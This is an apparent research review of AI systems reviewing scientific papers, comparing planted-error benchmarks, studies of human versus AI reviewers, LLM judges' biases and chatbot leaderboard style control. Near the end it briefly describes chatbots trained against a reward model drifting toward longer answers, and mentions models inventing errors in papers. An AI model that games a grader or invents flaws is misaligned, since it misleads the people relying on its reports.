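| LLM-Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Multi-Layered Review, one review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8% | 32.4% | 14.5% | 28.3% |
| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4% | 47.2% | 27.4% | 41.0% |

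The three existing systems, with their usual models, missed at least 85% of the sentences altered to contradict a main claim. This is a poor result, because the rest of the paper contradicts the altered sentence. The true detection rates are probably slightly higher, because o3 recognised only 87% of correct detections in a sample of 50 reviews.

AI reviewers detect contradictions less often as distance grows, and Teo and colleagues take this as support for their severity scale. But some of the distant contradictions may be impossible to detect. For example, if a paper mentions its threshold only once, changing it from 0.2 to 0.5 creates no contradiction that a reviewer can see.

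### Reading for comprehension first

Teo and colleagues developed the Multi-Layered Review system, which outlines a paper, rereads it to take detailed notes, and then writes the review. They credit much of the system's success to its emphasis on understanding the paper first.

Their comparisons only partly support this. LLM-Review's detection rate rose from 6.4% to 16.4% when they gave it the same Claude model, but they also removed a limit that had cut off long papers, so the gain can't be attributed to the model alone. Multi-Layered Review's detection rate was another 12 percentage points higher with the same model, but its instructions for the second reading included pointing out unsupported assertions, so that reading was already a search for faults. On a subset of the benchmark, combining the three steps into a single prompt reduced detection only to 24.8%. The instructions clearly helped,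 but separate readings seem to matter little. To isolate the effect of comprehension, the researchers would need to compare the system with a version that looks for the same faults without summarising the paper first.

An older result suggests that AI reviewers may find more errors when asked to look for them. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short papers, each with a deliberate error. GPT-4 did poorly when they asked it to review a paper as a whole, but it found the errors in 7 of the 13 when they asked it to check for them. Xi and colleagues point out that people, similarly, can get worse at judging each criterion when they judge many at once.

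The finding rests on only thirteen papers and one early model, and later work is consistent with it but does not quite confirm it. Xi and colleagues relied on it and asked their models only for errors, so *FLAWS* has no full reviews for comparison. In the AAAI benchmark, the system with dedicated stages beat a single prompt, but the stages also gave the model more time and tools. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) measured how much planted faults lowered an LLM's score for the whole paper. Overclaiming lowered it markedly, while technical errors often made little difference. This suggests that LLMs miss technical errors in full reviews, although a review can also mention an error without lowering the score.

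### What human reviewers miss

Neither *FLAWS* nor *Beyond Imitation* reports how many of the same errors human reviewers would find. The best-known human figures come from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two, and 16% found none. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, and training made little difference.

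These detection rates, 25% and 29%, are similar to the AI reviewers' rates, but the tests differ too much to rank people against AI. Each *BMJ* paper had several errors, and a reviewer who had already found two good reasons to reject it might well have stopped looking. The *BMJ* trials also didn't filter out easy errors, whereas Xi and colleagues did. Still, the trials show that a detection rate of 30% or 40% does not prove that AI reviewers are worse than people.

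Human reviewers also miss errors that anyone could check for in a minute. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Those papers were only about 1% of the ones accepted, and an invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. But several people had reviewed each paper, and presumably none of them looked up those references. Software that searches a database is well suited to checking whether references exist.

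### False alarms

Like the AAAI benchmark, *FLAWS* doesn't penalise false alarms, and GPT-5 listed about 22 passages for every planted error it found. If a person needed ten minutes to check each passage, finding one planted error would take more than three and a half hours. Some of the other passages may contain genuine mistakes, since conferences accept papers with errors, but the researchers did not check.

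Teo and colleagues asked authors to try Multi-Layered Review on their own manuscripts. Across 38 sessions, the authors agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated (68%) and with 92% of the strengths. Some of the rejected weaknesses may have been fair, because authors often dislike criticism of their own work. The authors also chose which comments to rate, so the actual false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 32%.

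Human reviewers raise false alarms too. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) found that their deficient comments often misunderstood the paper or raised concerns it had already answered. A fair comparison would count false alarms by human and AI reviewers on the same papers.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. In a sample of 50 contradictions from *Beyond Imitation*, human raters thought 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice the awkward transition before the scientific problem. The filtering in *FLAWS* makes planted errors harder to find, because it removes the ones that a model finds easily.

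Teo and colleagues also tested their system on 211 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors, and compared each review with the stated reason for withdrawal. The system raised a similar problem for 26% of the papers and exactly the same problem for 16%. The best of the other systems managed 18% and 9%. Vague withdrawal notices explain part of the gap between the two measures. One notice mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9", while the review said that the proofs of Lemmas 7 and 9 were unconvincing. A general doubt about two lemmas doesn't show that the reviewer had found the flaw, and the judge did not count it as an exact match, though that seems strict. Many of the papers were also long works of mathematics or physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers of about ten pages.

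*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a smaller test on four real errors in statistics or presentation that a human evaluator had found in biology papers. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught any of them, and both caught only a miscalculated percentage. All the models missed two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table. But GPT-5 also found three errors that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two. Because people miss errors too, a benchmark built from the errors they find could count a correct criticism as a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did raise some real false alarms, reporting errors that they had invented or distorted.

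Benchmarks built from published papers have another weakness: a model that remembers the original paper could notice an altered formula without working out why it is wrong. This problem grows as new models appear, though it doesn't affect every recent model equally. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested whether models recognised ICLR 2026 papers from the title alone. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60, while the earlier Opus 4.6 recognised only one and GPT-6 Astra recognised none. The *FLAWS* results come from 2025 models. Newer models may do better, but testing them fairly requires papers they have not seen.

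### Weaknesses that require judgment

A wrong formula is easier to plant in a paper than a defect of judgment, such as a research question that isn't worth asking. Researchers who study defects of judgment usually compare AI reviews with the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. This test is less reliable, because a human reviewer's complaint can be wrong.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), the largest such comparison, covers 1,404 submissions and up to eight LLM reviewers. Even with their reviews pooled, the LLMs missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This may not be a bad result, since a single human reviewer in the study by Fichtl and colleagues missed 73% of the weaknesses listed by the others, although the two studies may count matches differently. The more worrying finding is that adding LLM reviewers still left so many weaknesses undetected.

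The same study found that individual LLM scores agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did. But the LLMs' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with each other as those of humans. To see how much this matters, suppose that each reviewer's error has a variance of 1 and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

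ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If ρ is 0.15 for humans and three times as high (0.45) for LLMs, the average of eight LLM scores has an error variance of 0.52, while the average of three human scores has an error variance of 0.43. With these figures, no number of LLM reviewers could bring the variance below 0.45.

Repeated reviews by one model also miss errors. In *Beyond Imitation*, a single review caught 61% of the contradictions of main claims. Four reviews by the same system caught 73%, whereas four independent attempts at the single-review rate would catch 98%. Some contradictions are harder to find than others, and rereading with the same model doesn't help much with the harder ones.

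Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 LLMs, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Multiple-choice tests are very different from peer review, but the result suggests that better models won't necessarily give more independent opinions.

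LLMs and people also point out different weaknesses. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that LLMs criticised comparisons with baselines especially often, while human reviewers more often asked about computing costs. Teo and colleagues found that people were more critical of novelty than LLMs were. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), nearly all of the 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did.

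Human reviewers may be losing some independence too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap between critiques of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-generated or LLM-edited overlapped more than unflagged pairs. LLM use may not be the cause, since reviews in a similar style are easier to match, and the detector may flag reviewers who tend to raise common criticisms anyway. But if reviewers are getting their criticisms from the same few models, three reviews of a paper give an area chair less information than they used to.

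## Studies in which AI reviews beat human reviews

Two studies from 2026 are evidence that AI reviews have substance beyond their length and tidy presentation. In the first, scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from their own subfields, so a review's overall length and layout were less likely to sway their ratings. In the second, AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts, even after the researchers had rewritten the human reviews in the AI's style.

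### Three questions about each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 82 physical, biological and health science papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers close to their own work. (A different Kim led the ICML experiment.)

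The human criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early version of each paper. They could open its supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning the problem exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly. If so, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, where 1 covers matters such as typos and 2 means addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. If it scored at least 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 and has enough evidence.

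For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. The paper fits a curve to data and takes several of the curve's parameters from simulations. GPT-5.2 complained that it doesn't list these parameters, so outsiders could not reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the information is missing, so the criticism passes the first question. But CERN keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them, and the expert called the comment irrelevant. A significance score of 0 would end the process there, and nobody would check whether GPT-5.2's quotations support its point. Even a score of 1 would keep the criticism from being fully positive.

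Claude incorrectly objected that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias in climate models' pollution estimates. The paper describes a calibration procedure for this bias and gives the equation.

The table compares the AI reviewers with the human reviewers whom the scientists considered the best and worst on each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
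|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models had a higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human, but only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows roughly where that lead came from. The top-rated human made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.2 but spent a larger share of criticisms on small matters. Of every 100 criticisms by the top-rated human, about 92 were correct, 52 were also highly significant, and 48 met both criteria and had enough evidence. For GPT-5.2, the numbers were about 86, 62 and 60.

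The AI reviewers' instructions required quotations to back up each criticism, which may have helped their evidence scores. But this explains little of GPT-5.2's lead, because it would still have reached about 57% with the human reviewers' evidence rate.

### Hit rates and whole reviews

The limit of five criticisms probably affected the share of fully positive criticisms, which is a hit rate. Journal reviewers often list every small fix, including typos, and each one lowers their hit rate. A model limited to five criticisms may leave typos out. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it seems more likely to raise their hit rate.

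An author would have received about twice as many good criticisms from the top-rated human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, along with many more minor ones. The scientists rated 544 of the top-rated humans' 1,139 criticisms as fully positive, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's 442. Both counts include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them.

A later test suggests that raising the limit on criticisms need not lower the hit rate. GPT-5.4 made an average of 3.6 criticisms when allowed up to five and 7.4 when allowed up to 15, and its hit rate rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. However, an LLM judge rated the criticisms in that test.

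The scientists also compared whole reviews. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1%, and Gemini's in 30.3%. The best of up to three human reviewers is a high standard, though these results look worse than the hit rates. A fourth reviewer of the same general quality as three humans would come first only a quarter of the time. All three models did better than that, although their figures include ties.

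The scientists making these comparisons knew which reviews came from AI, since the survey asked them how the AI reviewers compared with the human ones. This could have made them harsher or more generous.

GPT-5.2 led because of its scores for significance, the measure on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they chose the same significance level 59.9% of the time. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but they marked most criticisms as correct, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between reviewers, but if the scientists shared a bias toward ambitious-sounding criticisms, that could create one.

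The models may also have benefited from training on the papers and their human reviews, which the journals had already published. Blocking the publishers' sites stopped the models from looking these up but could not remove anything they had already learned.

### What the AI reviewers raised and missed

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. Many of these were useful additions, since the scientists rated 82% of them as correct and 48% as fully positive.

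One finding that polished writing can't explain came from GPT-5.2's review of a paper that uses neural networks to describe electrons in solids. The central formula in the text multiplies separate terms for the two spin directions, but the published algorithm appears to multiply two identical terms. GPT-5.2 checked the code and concluded that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer had looked at the code. The expert was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly, because it takes too long.

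The AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether each pair of criticisms from two different reviews of the same paper made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. It counted 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers as matches, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans.

This sevenfold difference is partly due to the AI reviews making fewer criticisms. Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each make 18 pairs, and 21% of those is nearly four matches, so most of one review reappears in the other. Two human reviews with about nine criticisms each make 77 pairs, and 3% of those is two or three matches, so a bit more than a quarter of one review reappears in the other. By this measure, the AI reviewers still repeated each other about three times as much as the humans did.

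A single AI reviewer added about as much variety as another person would. It raised 27.1% of the criticisms in a given human review, and a second human raised 25.8%. Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the human criticisms, although they commented on the relevant part of the paper for 83.0% of them. An editor who replaced three human reviewers with the three models would lose about half of the human criticisms, much as in the larger comparison of LLM panels described earlier.

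Kim and colleagues also sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews, taken from the scientists' written comments, into 16 weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was not knowing what a field considers normal, as in the CERN example. Another 46 were about harsh or irrelevant demands, and 37 were about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it.

Complaints that the AI reviewers inflated minor issues are compatible with their high significance scores, because a reviewer can choose more important topics on average and still present the small ones as serious. The scores also don't measure tone, so a fair request for an extra check could score 2 even if the reviewer wrongly treated its absence as fatal. The scientists' comments were optional, so they are better evidence of what annoyed the scientists than of how often it happened.

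### When an LLM judge takes over from the scientists

Rating every new model this way would be very expensive, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, in which an LLM judge answers the same three questions about reviews of 78 papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge considers fully positive. Recall is the share of fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

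Claude Opus 4.5 had the best combined score, with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 38.4%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of 26.6%. Kim and colleagues say that the models remain substantially below the human ceiling, but low recall is not necessarily a poor result. A second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the criticisms in the first person's review.

The precision figures are more of a problem, because they should roughly match the scientists' ratings for the three original models:

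| Model | Fully positive according to scientists | Fully positive according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The judge rated GPT-5.2 and Claude much higher than the scientists did, but rated Gemini barely higher. The benchmark uses slightly fewer papers and probably new reviews, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

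Kim and colleagues validated the approach by showing that LLM judges agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with each other. But agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors lean in one direction. When two scientists disagree at random, their differences roughly cancel out over a whole set of criticisms. A judge that disagrees just as often but always errs upwards will inflate the total. The gap in the table makes the scientists' 60% a better estimate of GPT-5.2's quality than the benchmark's 89%, and it casts some doubt on the benchmark's rankings of newer models.

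### Claude against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that reviews academics' drafts before they are submitted to a journal. The service pays outside experts well, and good reviewers can expect to be asked again. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

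The study covers 124 submissions from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each submission under two conditions. In the first, it had the manuscript, the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools. In the second, it had specially written instructions and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews in each pair, both overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, theory, sources and figures, and rated them from 0 to 10.

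GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every comparison and had a higher average rating in all seven areas.

Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former editors of major journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the editors all judged the same ones. If the result is treated as only ten independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 97%, which is still above half.

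GPT-5.5 chose none of the 134 human reviews. If it had chosen them as often as the editors did, it would have picked about 18. Its choices may reflect real differences that the editors missed, or some feature of AI reviews that mattered less to the editors.

King and Worthington had hoped for a different result. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*) that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does.

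### Which explanations the checks rule out

Using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews rules out the simplest form of self-preference, but LLMs may also favour AI-written text in general. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. If GPT-5.5 had mainly preferred the AI's wording, the AI reviews should have lost their advantage. According to Turner, they kept it, and they also kept it when only reviews of similar length were compared.

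Rewriting alone shifted most of the 29 metrics discussed earlier, so style may still have contributed to the original margins. That contribution may not show up in a ranking, which counts narrow and wide wins the same. But style and length don't seem to be the main reason the AI reviews won.

King and Worthington also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. This is strong evidence against the idea that the AI reviews were fluent but wrong.

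It also seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found more incorrect criticisms in AI reviews than in those of the top-rated human. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper described the manuscript accurately, as did many complaints that the scientists found unreasonable. A reviewer can describe a paper accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and only a specialist may notice. Kim and colleagues also used the top-rated human as their standard. All three models had a higher share of correct criticisms than the lowest-rated human, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

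Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models that Kim and colleagues tested, and later models may be even better. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in medical papers. The human reviewers in the 2008 trial described earlier found 27%, but they may have stopped looking early.

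Comprehensiveness is harder to rule out. The rapidPeer guidelines call for comprehensive reviews of at least one and a half to two pages, and the judges used the same criteria. In the homework app example from the first section, one reviewer might write a page about the extra weekly lesson that made the comparison unfair, while another makes sensible remarks about the sources, theory, framing, prose, tables and methods but misses the lesson. The second reviewer would probably win in most of the seven areas, even though the first found the most important problem.

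Comparing reviews of similar length only partly removes the advantage of completeness, because a review can cover seven areas briefly or one in depth. Comprehensiveness is a reasonable goal for a service that helps authors revise their drafts, but a result based on it may not apply to a journal editor who wants to know whether a paper's main claim holds up. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) reports that reviews can become shorter and better supported without losing important issues, so a journal need not ask for long lists to get good coverage.

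Each study partly addresses a weakness in the other. Kim and colleagues rated criticisms one at a time and limited the AI reviewers to five, so they could not win by covering everything, but their scientists could see the difference in format. King and Worthington tested the effect of style but used criteria that reward coverage. AI reviews did well in both studies, so it is hard to argue that their apparent substance comes from style alone or coverage alone.

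Neither study measured whether the reviews led to better papers. Kim and colleagues' significance score is an expert's prediction that a change would help, and King and Worthington say they did not measure the effect of revisions. Authors might ignore half of a comprehensive review, or fix twenty small things and leave the main claim unchanged. A direct test would randomly give authors either an AI or a human review, then have experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each author received.

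King and Worthington warn that AI reviewing could push papers towards conventional arguments and conclusions, but they didn't measure its collective effects either. Kim and colleagues found that the models repeat each other's criticisms, which makes this more plausible, although the repeated criticisms aren't necessarily conventional.

### Objections to the Harvard study

Musgrave, a political scientist, argues in a newsletter that the study tested form more than scholarship because the judges did not have the papers. King and Worthington confirm that GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the reviews alone. Musgrave's objection to the rankings is serious because a judge without the paper cannot tell whether a review has missed the paper's biggest flaw, or whether a confident criticism is mistaken. The separate check of claims addresses many of the mistakes but not the omissions.

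Musgrave also says that the study has no placebo test to separate a preference for form from a preference for substance. This is mostly wrong, because rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style is such a test, and both the first version of the paper (22 October 2026) and the revised version (28 October) describe it. The revised version gives the robustness checks their own section, but King and Worthington do not appear to have replied to Musgrave publicly.

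Musgrave based these criticisms partly on a review of the study that he had requested from Claude Opus 5.5. If the point about the placebo came from Claude, it would be an example of the weakness that the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study mentioned 37 times, in which an AI reviewer says a paper lacks something it contains. But people make this mistake too, and Musgrave says the AI review both confirmed and extended his own reading.

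Musgrave's last objection is that the study scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria, while he thinks the best human reviewers pick out the few points that matter and help authors and editors reach a judgment. This is essentially the problem with comprehensiveness again, and probably the most important limit on the result. Musgrave still found the AI review of the study quick and pointed, and thought it amounted to a request for major revisions.

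*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further criticisms from researchers who had read the appendix. An LLM produced the dimensions on which the reviews were judged, and nobody compared these with dimensions people had produced independently. An LLM might well choose dimensions that LLMs do well on. This casts more doubt on the claim that AI won in every area than on the overall preference for AI reviews.

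Erz says the sample was also almost entirely quantitative. King and Worthington say it included purely qualitative studies, and both statements can be true if there were only a few of these. The result may therefore not apply to fields such as history, where a review depends more on interpretation than on checking methods.

Finally, the former editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. A general editor can recognise a thorough and constructive review but may not know that a criticism ignores normal practice in the field. In Kim and colleagues' study, where the judges were specialists, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer about half the time, compared with 87% for Claude when the editors judged. The judges' expertise may explain part of this gap, but the studies also used different models and human reviews.

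Erz accepts the basic finding despite these flaws. He thinks LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers, has used them on his own drafts for several years, and objects mainly to the implication that journals should stop using human reviewers. Turner distinguishes between helping authors improve a paper and deciding what to publish. King and Worthington's evidence concerns the first, and Turner thinks an accountable person should still do the second.

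### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points of substance than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal by Zancanaro and colleagues (2026), two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven quality criteria.

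The most likely explanation is that the first study examined what the reviews said about the papers, while the second measured how good editors thought the reviews were. An editor could rate a review highly for being clear and balanced even if it made few specific points.

Differences between models could also matter, since the *BMJ Open* study tested only ChatGPT, but an editor has rated older models' reviews highly too. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, review five submissions to the *BMJ*. An experienced editor rated their 25 reviews and ten human ones from 1 to 5 on eight questions. The models averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviewers, and 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00.

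The largest gap was in comments on the writing, organisation, tables and figures, where AI reviews scored 3.72 and human reviews 1.80. Much of this concerns surface quality, which a specialist reviewer may reasonably leave to the journal's editors. The figures are only a first indication, because one editor rated reviews of just five papers. Alahdab and colleagues plan to extend the study to 200 submissions at four journals, add a second editor to check the ratings, and survey authors about the reviews they received.

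## Chatbot rankings and training against a grader

The former editors in the Harvard study read pairs of reviews and chose the better one in each. Chatbots are ranked in much the same way, on a far larger scale. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for one. The votes partly reflect length and formatting. Developers also train chatbots on preferences like these, so a taste for long, tidy answers changes how the chatbots write as well as distorting their rankings.

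### From votes to a ranking

A simple share of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each chatbot a strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

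Two chatbots with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning. If one's strength is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%.

In August 2024, the group then running the site, LMSYS (2024), published a version of the ranking that controls for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the extra term they added:

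P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ·z).

The term z measures how A's answer differs from B's in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The weights γ measure how strongly each difference sways voters, and the same regression estimates both the weights and the strengths. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) give a z of −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give −0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

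This example uses illustrative numbers and treats length as the only style feature. When A and B write equally long answers, A wins 55% of the votes. When A writes 200 tokens and B writes 600, A wins only 45%. In the equal-length contests z is 0, so a − b is the logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20. In the others z is (200 − 600)/800, or −0.5, and the logarithm of 45/55 is −0.20. The weight γ must be 0.8, because 0.20 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.20. If B nearly always writes three times as much as A, the plain ranking puts B ahead, and the style-controlled ranking puts A ahead by the same margin.

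This works only because the lengths vary. If A always wrote 200 tokens and B always wrote 600, we could not tell from their contests whether voters liked B's content or its length. Arena's regression avoids this problem by using one γ for all chatbots, which assumes that extra length sways voters equally whoever wrote it.

In 2024, the correction dropped two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place. Length was the dominant factor and mattered much more than formatting.

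### The same bias in LLM judges

AlpacaEval, an automated ranking, had introduced a similar correction a few months earlier. Its LLM judge compares each chatbot's answers with a fixed baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto fitted a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input. They used it to calculate the win rate each chatbot would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

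Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet control for length, so the increase suggests that the LLM judge favored long answers even more than human voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected ranking was closer to the truth, since both rankings measured preferences.

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and how models performed on more concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy. Newer judges may do better than the ones in this study, but they still responded to form in the tests with reworded reviews described earlier.

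### How rankings treat style in 2026

Arena still uses style control, but not for every ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its ranking of chatbots that search the web to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. *Text style control is out of sync*, a complaint by the user andreferretti, shows that Arena was still publishing a style-controlled table for text in 2026.

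Arena has also applied the method to biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

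The 2026 entries in Arena's changelog do not show how many places style control now moves a typical chatbot. A shift of one or two places would be hard to interpret anyway, because a July 2025 change to the rankings widened the confidence intervals and left more models tied. The site started giving more weight to contests between models that rarely met, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

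Developers can also please voters in ways that controlling for four visible features does not address. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that LMArena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers testing models on the site privately, without disclosure, and reporting scores selectively. A developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as from any real improvement, and controlling for style does not remove the effect of luck.

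Arena's newer ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, relies less on votes and uses signals such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to try again. Polish probably affects these signals less, but they can have other flaws. Until September 2026, the score for steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

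### When users value the format

Many users have good reasons to prefer a well-formatted answer. A table makes five phone contracts easier to compare, and numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. If formatting helps the reader, a score that removes its effect leaves out part of the answer's quality.

Length is even harder to classify. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can't separate the value of the explanation from the effect of its length. Suppose half of the 0.8 in the example reflects useful content that longer answers tend to contain. A fair correction would then use 0.4, which changes the log-odds from −0.20 to 0. A and B would be equally good, which means the original ranking overrated B and full style control would overrate A.

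Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they hope to run randomised trials. A trial could show different voters the same content in different formats, much as Goldberg and colleagues did with padded reviews.

The right ranking also depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will like should probably use the uncorrected votes. Neither ranking helps much in judging which chatbot is more accurate, because voters often can't check the facts in an answer, and a short, plain answer that confidently states an error can still win.

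### Training on predicted preferences

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train chatbots. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. The usual formula is again Bradley–Terry, with a strength for each answer instead of each chatbot. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The chatbot writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

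A ranking measures a finished chatbot, but training against a grader repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to score higher, so even the slight bias toward length mentioned in the first section can keep making its answers longer.

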